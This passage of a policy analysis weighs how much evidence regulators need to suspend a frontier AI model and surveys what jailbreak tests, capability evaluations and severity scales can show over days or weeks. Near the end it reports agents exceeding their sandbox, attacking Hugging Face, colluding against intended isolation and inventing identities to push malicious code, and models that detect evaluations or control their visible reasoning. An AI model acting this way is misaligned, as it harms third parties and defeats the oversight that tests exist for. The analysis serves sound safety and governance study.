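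If the same company built both the model and the chatbot, the AI Office has the powers of a national product-safety authority over the chatbot, and may be able to restrict the chatbot instead of the model.

The Commission's powers over models took effect on August 2, 2026, seven weeks after Lutnick suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 93 against any developer.

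## How much proof to require at the emergency stage and at full review

The European Commission needs "serious and substantiated concern" before it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk. At a FRONTIER Act hearing, the Secretary of Commerce would need "adequate evidence". An official could not tell from either phrase whether to suspend a model that has a 40% chance of being dangerous. That depends on how bad it would be to suspend a safe model compared with leaving a dangerous one in use.

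### Weighing the two mistakes

Officials can leave a dangerous model running, or they can suspend a safe one. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let *H* be the expected daily harm that a suspension averts if the model is dangerous, and *L* the daily loss that it causes if the model is safe. A day's suspension then has an expected benefit of *pH* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, so officials should suspend if

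*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*H* + *L*) > *L*, and therefore

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

If leaving a dangerous model on and turning a safe one off would do equal harm, officials should suspend a model when it is more likely dangerous than not. If leaving a dangerous model on would do nine times as much harm as turning a safe one off, a probability of danger just above 10% is enough.

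*H* already includes the chance that nobody attacks. A dangerous model with a 1-in-100 chance each day of causing a $10 billion attack has an *H* of $100 million. *H* also counts only the harm the order prevents, so it is close to zero if attackers can get the same help elsewhere or have already downloaded the weights. Anthropic's main defence in June amounted to a claim that *H* was low, because it argued that Kimi K2.7 and other models could do everything in Amazon's report. If so, officials could have been right about the bypass and still gained little from the suspension.

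American judges face a similar choice when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction. The Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986) arose when a small maker of surgical staplers tried to end its contract with a much larger distributor. The distributor sued, and a trial judge ordered the manufacturer to respect the contract until the trial. The appeals court explained that a judge at this stage has an incomplete record, is quite likely to be wrong, and should choose the course that makes a mistake less costly. It would grant an injunction only if

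*P* × *H*<sub>p</sub> > (1 − *P*) × *H*<sub>d</sub>

Here *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*<sub>p</sub> is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and *H*<sub>d</sub> is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning can still get an injunction if refusing it would hurt the plaintiff more than 1.5 times as much as granting it would hurt the defendant.

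The court offered this to show how the factors judges already considered fit together, not as a new legal standard. It warned against forcing those factors into a "quantitative straitjacket". It also counted harm to third parties on whichever side they were on. In an AI case, a court would weigh harm to people who depend on a water plant against harm to the cyber defenders who lost access to Mythos. The court also counted the harm to a defendant that has to bargain its way out of an injunction. Some of Anthropic's promises about future models might count as this kind of harm.

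Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, reaches the same rule in *Burden of Proof* (2012) by asking how strong the evidence of harm should be before a tribunal stops a future activity. If the tribunal accepts slightly weaker evidence, it will stop a few more harmful activities and a few more harmless ones. It should keep lowering its standard until the loss from stopping those additional harmless activities equals the gain from stopping the additional harmful ones. Kaplow shows that this point depends on how common harmful cases are, how strongly the evidence points to harm, and what is at stake on each side. The ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, leaves out the stakes, so it gives the best result only if stopping a harmless activity and allowing a harmful one happen to do equal harm.

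Kaplow points out that nobody would accept a 50% rule in medicine. A doctor might recommend a cheap, harmless vitamin to a patient who probably doesn't need it, but wouldn't start a dangerous cancer treatment on the same odds. He concludes that the right probability threshold for stopping activities that could do great harm can be very low.

### Why a longer order does not automatically need more proof

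If the daily costs stay the same, a year's suspension needs no stronger proof than a two-week one under the formula, although the water-plant example suggested otherwise. Over *n* days, officials compare the expected cost of leaving a dangerous model online, *p* × *nH*, with the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − *p*) × *nL*. Both costs grow in proportion to *n*, so it cancels out. If *H* is $100 million and *L* is $60 million, the threshold is 37.5% on both day 1 and day 60.

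A longer order therefore doesn't by itself justify a higher standard, but a growing daily loss might. A customer may wait a week for a model to come back, but after a month the customer may have rebuilt its software around a competitor's model. *H* can also change. It falls if the owners of water plants replace the vulnerable controllers, which raises the threshold, and it rises if the jailbreak spreads to more attackers.

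The other possible reason is that officials could have gathered more evidence. On the first night, nobody can have the results of a three-week laboratory test. If officials still have only three plausible answers out of ten after two months, they have either not run the test or not reported the results.

### A worked example in three stages

The following figures are invented and in millions of dollars. *H* is 100 a day throughout. Suspending a safe model for *t* days costs 50*t* + 2*t*² in total, so the daily loss starts at about 50 and grows. The law divides the suspension into three stages and requires officials to justify each separately. For each stage, *L* is the average daily loss, calculated by dividing the loss added during that stage by the stage's length in days.

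| Stage | Added loss if the model is safe | Average *L* per day | Threshold, *L* / (*L* + 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 5 | 300 | 60 | 0.375 |
| Days 5 to 45 | 6,000 | 150 | 0.60 |
| Days 45 to 90 | 14,400 | 320 | 0.76 |

Suppose *p* starts at 0.4, perhaps because 40 out of 100 similar alarms were genuine. That is just enough to justify suspension for the first five days, which averts an expected 200 in harm and causes an expected 180 in losses, for a net gain of 20.

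If officials learn nothing more, the order should end on day 5, because 0.4 is below 0.60. Continuing to day 45 would avert an expected 1,600 but cost 3,600. The order should end because the original suspicion no longer justifies the cost of keeping the model off, even though nobody has found the model to be safer.

Now suppose a test is ready by day 5. It catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Out of 100 alarms, it would flag 36 of the 40 dangerous models and 12 of the 60 safe ones. If this model fails the test, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 36 out of 48, or 0.75. If it passes, the probability drops to 4 out of 52, or about 0.08, and the model should go back online.

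With a positive result, the order can continue to day 45. But a probability of 0.75 is just short of the 0.76 needed for the last stage, so officials would need more evidence. A second positive result from an equally good test would raise the probability to 0.93, provided the two tests don't tend to make the same mistakes. Running the first test again might only repeat its original error.

The length of the renewal matters too. At a probability of 0.75, each extra day is worthwhile until about day 62, when the daily loss reaches 300. A 45-day renewal is not worthwhile because the losses in its last month are so large, but a two-week renewal easily would be. If the law allows only long renewals, officials may have to choose between keeping a model off too long and restoring it too soon.

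The example keeps *H* constant for simplicity. Strictly, *H* should be the harm averted minus the value of the model's ordinary uses, because suspension deprives customers of those uses even if the model is dangerous. If that lost value grew over time, *H* would shrink and the thresholds would rise even faster.

However, the loss can't grow forever, because a model is worth only so much. Once a better one comes out, another month's suspension may add very little to the loss. The threshold of proof could then start to fall, although a developer would resent being told that its model could stay suspended because it was now obsolete.

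### When the harm is much larger, or unknown

The result depends heavily on *H*. The next table keeps the same losses and stages but changes the daily harm from a dangerous model.

| *H*, in $ millions a day | Days 0 to 5 | Days 5 to 45 | Days 45 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 60% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 13% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 3% |

If *H* is 1,000, the original 40% suspicion is enough to justify suspension for all 90 days, even if nobody runs a test. A negative result would still end the order on day 5, since 8% is below 13%. If *H* is 10,000, the model should stay off for the full 90 days even after passing the test. The standard still rises, but the required probability remains tiny.

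Plausible assumptions could produce these differences in *H*. For a $10 billion attack, a 1-in-1,000 chance each day gives an *H* of 10, and a 1-in-10 chance gives an *H* of 1,000. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, a 1-in-100 chance each day gives an *H* of 10,000. Nobody has enough experience of AI-assisted attacks to choose confidently between these rows, yet the first-stage threshold ranges from 86% to less than 1% across them. An official could therefore choose *H* to get the answer they wanted.

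When *H* is very large, the formula can also justify suspending models that no one has raised an alarm about. If every frontier model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and *H* is 10,000, all of them would be suspended for five days. A legislature that wants that result should openly debate a general moratorium. An emergency power over individual models should require specific evidence about the model in question, however large the possible harm.

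The loss from a suspension is easier to estimate, because the developer knows its sales and its customers. But the developer also has a strong incentive to exaggerate the loss, and so do customers who are suing, as Legion was in June.

The formula is most useful for identifying what a disagreement is about. Two people who agree that a model is 40% likely to be dangerous may still disagree about suspending it because one is imagining a burst water main and the other a pandemic. More laboratory work on the jailbreak wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Kaplow suggests that a tribunal can use a different threshold for each kind of case it can distinguish. Congress could therefore set a lower standard of proof for biological weapons than for property damage, without asking officials to calculate *H* during an emergency.

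It could also keep the familiar legal standards by choosing carefully what officials have to prove. When *H* is 100, the three thresholds roughly match those standards. The first is below 50%, the second is a little above it, and the third is about 75%, which some people loosely associate with clear and convincing evidence. When *H* is 1,000, even the third threshold is only 24%, so a "more likely than not" standard would put many dangerous models back online. But officials might have to show only that the model more likely than not produces working attack code that people can't get elsewhere. The trigger would deal separately with how likely an attack has to be. Judges would have a standard they know how to use, and officials wouldn't have to prove that an attack was coming.

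### What European courts ask for

For decades, the EU's courts have reviewed bans on products whose risks are uncertain without requiring a particular probability of harm. They rely on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a possible danger before scientists have established that it is real. The cases involve farm products, where an unnecessary ban costs a company money but a missed danger could harm many people.

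In December 1998 the EU's governments, acting through the Council, withdrew permission to use four antibiotics in animal feed. They feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the drugs and pass that resistance on to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the sole maker of one of the drugs, challenged the ban in court. It cited the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition, which had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought that Denmark's data didn't justify a ban. The committee had also said that a full risk assessment would need better figures on how much resistance spread from farms.

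The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002 and set limits that Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle*. Authorities don't need conclusive proof of a danger or its severity, and they can act when a full assessment is impossible "in the time available". But they can't act on "mere conjecture", and they must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow from independent experts who are open about their work.

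The court also divided the decision between scientists and politicians. Scientists estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, while elected governments and the institutions that answer to them decide how much risk society should accept. Roughly, scientists supply *p* and much of *H*, and politicians choose the threshold. Politicians may reject the scientists' assessment only if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

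That last requirement would have been useful in June. If CAISI already thought before the order that Fable 5's safeguards were strong, Lutnick would have had to give technical reasons for disagreeing, or say that his concern was something else, such as Chinese access. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary to give reasons for rejecting the Under Secretary's advice.

Pfizer's case is a poor model for timing, however. The Council called its ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research, but the judgment came almost four years later. The judges also left the authorities wide discretion and wouldn't choose between competing scientific opinions unless there was an obvious error, so a developer with the better evidence could still lose.

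The standard was stricter in the European Court of Justice's *Monsanto and Others* (2011), which concerned MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the Commission had authorised in 1998. In December 2007, France suspended the use of the seed until February 9, 2008, at the latest. On February 7, the agriculture minister replaced the suspension with a planting ban that had no fixed end date and would last until the EU decided whether to renew the maize's authorisation.

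The law on genetically modified food and feed allows emergency measures only if a product is evidently likely to pose a serious risk. The court held that this means a significant risk that clearly endangers health or the environment, supported by new evidence from reliable scientific data. It did not lower this standard for temporary orders. Even a short suspension needs a risk assessment that is "as complete as possible in the particular circumstances".

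The court confirmed the strict approach in a 2017 case from Udine, Italy. Agence Europe's *GMO products cannot be banned if they do not present an evident* reports that neither the Commission nor a national government may take emergency measures against a genetically modified product unless a serious risk is evident. EUbusiness notes that the precautionary principle still lets governments act on risks that scientists don't fully understand, but under the ruling they can't use it to avoid this requirement.

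Modified crops go through a demanding scientific evaluation before anyone can sell them, which can explain the difference from Pfizer's case. That evaluation should lower the initial probability that a crop is dangerous, so new evidence of danger has to be stronger to justify a ban, even though officials have the least time to collect evidence in an emergency.

The same logic could apply to AI. An alarm about a model that CAISI has tested for months should need more evidence than the same alarm about a model that nobody outside the company has examined. This would give developers a reason to volunteer for testing. The higher standard makes sense only if the tests looked for the danger in question, though, and a new jailbreak is often one the testers didn't think of.

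European judges have also required officials to consider the harm a ban could do. In 2013 the Commission restricted several insecticides because of the risk to bees. The General Court of the European Union upheld the limits on three of them but annulled those on a fourth, fipronil, because the Commission hadn't assessed their impact beforehand (*The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions introduced at EU*, 2018). In the formula's terms, the Commission had acted without estimating *L*. The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act doesn't require such an estimate. A few paragraphs on who uses the model and what they would do without it could serve as one, and wouldn't delay an order much.

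### A duty to look for more evidence

The requirement that an assessment be "as complete as possible" can become stricter over time. In the water-plant example, ten attempts at the jailbreak might be as complete an assessment as possible on Monday night. Three weeks later, the laboratory might have finished its work, and those ten attempts would no longer be enough. But if officials never have to renew the order, they make no later decision that a court could test against the stricter requirement.

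International trade law lets countries take some provisional safety measures on less evidence than it normally requires. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from diseases, pests and contaminated food. It normally requires a country to base these rules on scientific evidence, so that safety doesn't become an excuse for keeping out foreign goods. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a country to adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, but the country must seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable period.

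In 1999 the organisation's Appellate Body applied Article 5.7 to a Japanese rule that required fruit exporters to show separately for each variety that their pest treatment worked. Japan argued that the rule was provisional, but it hadn't looked for evidence on whether varieties differed in a way that mattered. The Appellate Body ruled against Japan. It explained that the reasonable period for reviewing a provisional rule depends partly on how hard the missing information is to get, and in this case getting it would have been fairly easy.

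This approach suits AI models because it doesn't require officials to prove more than the science allows. If a laboratory needs 60 days to test attack code on a real plant, officials who commission the test in the first week meet the standard, while those who wait until day 40 don't, even if they are just as worried. The weakness is that "reasonable" sets no fixed deadline. Article 5.7 has no automatic lapse, and only another government can bring a case under it, which usually takes far longer than a frontier model stays new.

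A duty to search can also change what officials should believe. In the worked example, with *p* at 0.4 and the same test, suppose there is an even chance that officials have run the test by now, and that they would announce a positive result but not a negative one. If they announce nothing, a judge should lower *p* to about 0.29. The chance of an announcement by now would be 45% for a dangerous model but only 10% for a safe one, so silence is mild evidence that the model is safe, and the judge can draw that inference without accusing anyone of hiding anything. Requiring officials to report every test, including negative ones, would give the judge much better evidence.

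### The case for one low standard throughout

Someone who thinks a frontier model could kill thousands of people may see little point in requiring more proof at full review than at the emergency stage. When *H* is very large, all the thresholds are low, and a single standard such as reasonable suspicion is simpler to apply. Officials wouldn't have to argue about which stage they were in, and developers would gain nothing by stalling until a higher standard applied.

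A constant standard also avoids releasing a model when nobody has learned anything reassuring about it. In the worked example, the model with no test comes back online on day 5 at the same 40% probability that justified turning it off. The calculation justifies this, given the assumed losses, but it would be hard to explain to the owner of a water plant that the model is going back online because it has become too valuable to keep off, even though it is as likely to be dangerous as when it was suspended.

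The strongest reason for a low standard is that some dangers are harder to test for than others. Suppose the best available test caught half of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones. A positive result would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 0.4 to only 0.625. The order would narrowly pass the 0.60 threshold but fall far short of the standard at day 45. An equally dangerous model could stay suspended longer because its danger was easier to demonstrate. A developer might therefore benefit from building a system that outsiders find difficult to examine.

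This is a good objection to a fixed schedule of rising probabilities. It is weaker against a rule that requires more evidence only when officials could reasonably have obtained it, because such a rule doesn't demand results from a test that doesn't exist yet. A permanently low standard can also discourage testing, since officials have little reason to pay for a test when one negative result can't change the decision, as in the row where *H* is 10,000. The developer would have to keep producing evidence while its model stayed offline, with no clear idea of how much would satisfy officials.

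### The case for a high standard from the start

The argument for requiring strong proof on the first day is that the largest loss might come at once, if news of the suspension makes customers cancel their contracts. In the worked example, losses instead start small and grow. Suppose a false alarm costs $2 billion on the first day and $20 million a day after that, and *H* is still $100 million. A five-day order would need a probability of 81%. Once the first-day loss had occurred, each further day would need only 17%.

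A standard based on these numbers would start high and fall later, the opposite of the usual proposal. It would also make longer orders easier to justify, because a 45-day suspension judged as a whole would need only 39%. The published accounts of the June shutdown don't show which pattern its losses followed, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many customers had left by the time Fable 5 returned.

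False alarms could also be much more common than the example assumes. If only 5 in 100 alarms are genuine, a positive result on the same test raises the probability from 5% to 19%, so most of the models that fail it would be safe. Kaplow stresses that these starting rates matter greatly when a tribunal is controlling future activity, although people are often reluctant to use them. Officials have no real figures for AI, because there has been only one suspension so far and there is no agreement on whether that alarm was genuine. They could at least record how each alarm turned out.

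Kaplow's most relevant argument for a high standard of proof is that it may be especially valuable where a government could use the legal system against its opponents, since officials can concentrate their resources on one target or even invent evidence. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this concern plausible. But Kaplow also recognizes that nobody can reliably identify abusive cases in advance, and that if every case needs very strong proof, officials will also fail to stop real dangers. An outside reviewer can check the government's motives without making it harder to suspend a model that everyone agrees is alarming.

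A low standard of proof could influence developers before any suspension is ordered. Kaplow gives the example of revoking a driving licence, which keeps one person off the road and also discourages others from driving drunk. Fear of suspension might likewise make a developer spend more on safeguards before release. But it might also make a careful developer delay a safe model, or make a company hesitate to tell the government about a jailbreak in its own product. Officials depend on such reports, so a low standard could leave them with fewer warnings.

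With a high standard, harm could happen while officials collect evidence. In the worked example, if officials needed 75% from the start and had to wait five days for the test, they would give up an expected net benefit of only $20 million. With an *H* of $1 billion a day, they would give up about $1.8 billion. Someone who expects most AI emergencies to resemble the smaller case can reasonably prefer a high standard throughout, but it is a bad rule for a model that might help start a pandemic next week.

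### What a rising standard should require

Most two-stage proposals assume that the full review should require stronger proof than the emergency stage. Losses from a suspension support this only if they grow as it continues, which will vary from model to model and is hard to know in advance. The availability of evidence is a more dependable reason, because investigators can almost always learn something in six weeks that they couldn't learn in one evening.

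The standard of proof also affects how officials behave. Kaplow suggests that enforcers who face a higher standard may drop their weaker cases and put more effort into the rest, and cites research on how courts' demands for evidence change what agencies try to find out. A regulator that must produce a test result by day 45 has a reason to book the laboratory on day 1, whereas it could wait without losing anything if the standard never rose.

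For full review, a legislature might do better to require officials to do more work than to make them prove a higher probability of harm. At the emergency stage, officials would need specific facts about the model and a short explanation of why they couldn't wait. To continue the order, they would have to test the current version, report all the results, estimate the losses caused by the suspension, and respond to any technical advice they had rejected. If a necessary test took longer, they could ask for a short extension by showing that they had started it promptly.

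Such a rule still needs a minimum level of proof. Otherwise, officials could run every required test, find almost nothing, and renew the order because they had followed the procedure. But the minimum could stay the same throughout. In the example with an *H* of $1 billion, a fixed minimum of 10% would have allowed the original suspension and ended it after one negative test. If nobody had run the test, the original suspicion would still have met the minimum and the model would have stayed suspended, so requiring officials to run the tests matters as much as where the minimum is set.

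## What technical tests can establish in days and in weeks

Officials who must test a suspended model before renewing an order need to find out what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, how much it adds to the tools attackers already have, and whether a fix works. In 2026 testers answered some of these questions within hours and were still working on others after a month.

### What the model can do

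Testers measure a model's abilities by giving it difficult tasks with its safeguards switched off. For hacking, they often use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to find a protected piece of data. The developer has to cooperate, because ordinary customers can't turn off the classifiers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside groups couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 in June because the system refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that in its own cyber tests, Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8. An agency that ran a standard hacking test on the public product would therefore mostly have measured Opus 4.8.

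With the right access, a first round of testing takes days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times on seven models over about four days in late July.

Test results can overstate or understate what a model can do. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that AISI's cyber ranges don't yet include active defenders or penalties for setting off alerts, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a real company. Other tests are unfairly hard. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken in the way the task requires, so failing on those targets is not evidence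 of a model's limits.

A test can also become too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls one result on running influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the test appears saturated, meaning models already score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

Testers can establish that a model is able to write working attack code by getting it to do so, but a failed attempt does not rule out the ability, because they may have used poor prompts, given the model the wrong tools or stopped too early.

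In the earlier worked example, passing a test that catches 90% of dangerous models cut the probability of danger from 40% to about 8%. If testers would find a dangerous ability only half the time, then out of 100 models, 40 of them dangerous, they would catch 20 and clear 80. Twenty of those 80 would be dangerous, so a clean result would cut the probability only to 25%. Officials can't interpret a clean result without some idea of how good the testers are, and that is hard to measure in an emergency.

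The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated. An agency could use the paper's software to measure how easily models recognise its own tests before it needs them.

It's less clear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes the results. *SayDo* (2026) tested models in hazardous situations, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its visible reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Some of that gap may come from the situations, since an obviously dangerous scene may also look more like a test. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in an evaluation and that refusing might be the right answer, but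 then carried out the dangerous instruction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

Testers can't rely on the model's written reasoning to settle the matter. The GPT models in *SayDo* returned their reasoning too rarely for firm conclusions, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

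In jailbreak tests, a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters mainly when the result is negative, because working attack code is dangerous whatever the model suspected when it wrote it. An autonomous agent might also behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere, if it mistakes a real target for part of a fictional exercise.

### Whether the safeguards hold

Testers looking for jailbreaks attack the version that the public uses, and may need only an ordinary account to start. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in April AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that AISI got past Fable 5's safeguards in single exchanges within hours and extended the method to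 longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak can still be true if AISI's method unlocked only a narrow range of abilities.

Automated attacks test models more broadly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made hundreds of thousands of attempts to break the two models, based on 7,826 harmful goals. The study appeared on June 16, but customers had lost access to Fable 5 on June 12, so unless the team had early access, it tested that model in about three days. Both models resisted most attacks, and the successful ones mainly used methods that adjust to the model's replies. A panel of three other AI models rechecked every apparent success, which removes false alarms but can't recover successes that the first check missed.

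A clean test result can also go out of date. In January, testers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, AISI published a stronger method that needs only the model's outward responses, and CNAS thinks the method made jailbreaks easier to find again. The January result was still accurate, but it covered only the methods testers had at the time.

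### What the model adds to existing tools

To find out whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new, a reviewer runs the same tasks on other models and on ordinary security software. The reviewer needs the original prompts and outputs, and accounts with a few rival developers. The tests should take a few days at most when the tasks are small, as they were in the comparison Anthropic ran on Amazon's findings.

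Easy targets, like the flaws in Amazon's report, can hide differences between models. Harder targets produce more complicated results, and someone has to check whether those results work, which takes three weeks in the water-plant example.

The result of the comparison can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have given attackers something valuable, but a model that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. Such a change can happen within months. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is most of what Anthropic says Amazon's bypass unlocked in June. Officials renewing an order should therefore repeat the comparison even if neither the model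 nor the jailbreak has changed.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

On June 30 Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, it published an early draft of a full scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. The criteria are:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
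- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort, and how little skill with AI models, an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get an initial level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. Reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself and a weakness that will take a long time to fix.

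The two bypasses below are invented.

| | Minor bypass | Severe bypass |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A prompt from a public forum gets the model to point out one flaw that free scanners already find | A prompt from a public forum gets the model to write expert-level attacks on many kinds of industrial controller, which no other available model can do |
| Capability gain | Zero | Highest |
| Breadth | Zero | Highest |
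| Ease of weaponisation | Highest | Highest |
| Discoverability | Highest | Highest |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Anyone can find and use the minor bypass, but it still scores CJS-0 because it gives attackers nothing new. If only one trusted researcher knew the severe one, its discoverability would drop to zero and its initial level might fall too, but a leak could quickly reverse this.

The scale would have been of limited use on the first night of the water-plant case. The agency could have scored discoverability by asking the researcher whom she had told, and roughly estimated ease of weaponisation from the three successes in ten tries. But it couldn't have scored capability gain until the laboratory had tested the code, and the other three scores matter only if there is a capability gain.

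Adding up scores also reflects the danger from some attackers better than from others. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but someone who wants to poison one city's water needs only one. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous. Anthropic's draft addresses this by letting the assessor raise the level, so the hardest cases depend on judgement, which at present may be the developer's own. The scale covers only hacking, so it can't grade a jailbreak that helps with a pathogen.

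Rival schemes score jailbreaks on different criteria. CNAS proposes universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Depth" is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a conversation or a long autonomous task, which Anthropic doesn't score separately. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores techniques from 0 to 10, with 40% of the weight on how many vendors and models a technique affects. If testers tried a technique on ten models from five vendors and it worked on only one model, it could score at most 6.65, however dangerous the output. That weighting is a poor guide to suspending one model, because a suspension does the most good when no other model offers the same help, though it may be sensible for ranking techniques across the industry.

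Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomed a common scale, comparing it to the scores security teams use for software flaws. Anthropic itself reported in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. No government or rival developer appears to have formally adopted the scale. On June 26, CNAS was still urging CAISI and the NSA to set up a standing process for judging jailbreaks. The US government doesn't seem to have published its own severity criteria since then. A June headline, backlist's *White House and Anthropic work on a jailbreak severity framework*, suggests officials were at least involved in the early discussions.

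### Whether a fix works

To check a fix, testers repeat the original attack, try variations on it, and confirm that the model still answers harmless requests. They need to test the exact version that customers will use. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how effective the final version was.

Repeating an attack takes hours, but a small number of attempts gives little evidence of how often it succeeds. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 300 straight failures, testers can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. After ten, the exact formula lets them be equally confident only that it is below 26%.

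In the water-plant example, the jailbreak worked in three of ten attempts on the Monday night. Suppose the developer installs a patch and the next ten attempts all fail. A jailbreak that works 20% of the time could easily succeed in three of ten attempts, and even if the patch did nothing, it would fail ten times in a row about one time in nine.

A low success rate may still be too high. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. So even with Anthropic's new classifier, it matters a lot whether the few answers that still get through are really too vague to help an attacker.

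Fixes that change how an agent behaves can be partial. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but 30% is hardly reassuring, and AISI had no chance to check the result before the model's release.

### How long reviews took in 2026

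AISI's July tests turned into an incident, so they also show how quickly a well-prepared office can investigate its own systems. On the morning of July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun on July 25, and nobody had been watching for it.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. It published its findings on August 4, a week after the alert, according to RANE's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026).

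Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, against one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests, but only weakly, that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour, because the runs weren't independent trials. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI had also allowed internet access, switched off the developers' classifiers and, by mistake, given some agents instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means. A week was enough to reconstruct most of what happened, but not to learn how likely the behaviour is elsewhere or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

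METR staff had by then begun a harder job at OpenAI. On July 29, they and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, agreed to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended 16 days earlier. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, and published their findings on August 26. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

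The investigators worked with about 285 agent transcripts on their first two visits and had reviewed about 1,300 by the end. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scoring worked. An official who acted on the first account would have been right about the break-in but probably wrong about the motive, which affects what needs fixing.

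The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They saw no sign that the agents had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out.

The investigation also left out several questions that officials would want answered before letting a model return, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. METR says a full root-cause investigation could take weeks or months. It might involve rerunning the models in similar situations, searching the training data, and retraining without parts of that data.

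The June 2 executive order allows up to 30 days for voluntary review before release, but no measurements of how long these reviews take seem to be public.

### What fits into 5, 30, 45 and 90 days

The table gives a rough estimate based on these cases, assuming that reviewers get access on the first day.

| Period | What reviewers can probably establish | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Whether the bypass is real, how often it works, and whether other models can do the same simple tasks | Whether complicated attack code works on real equipment |
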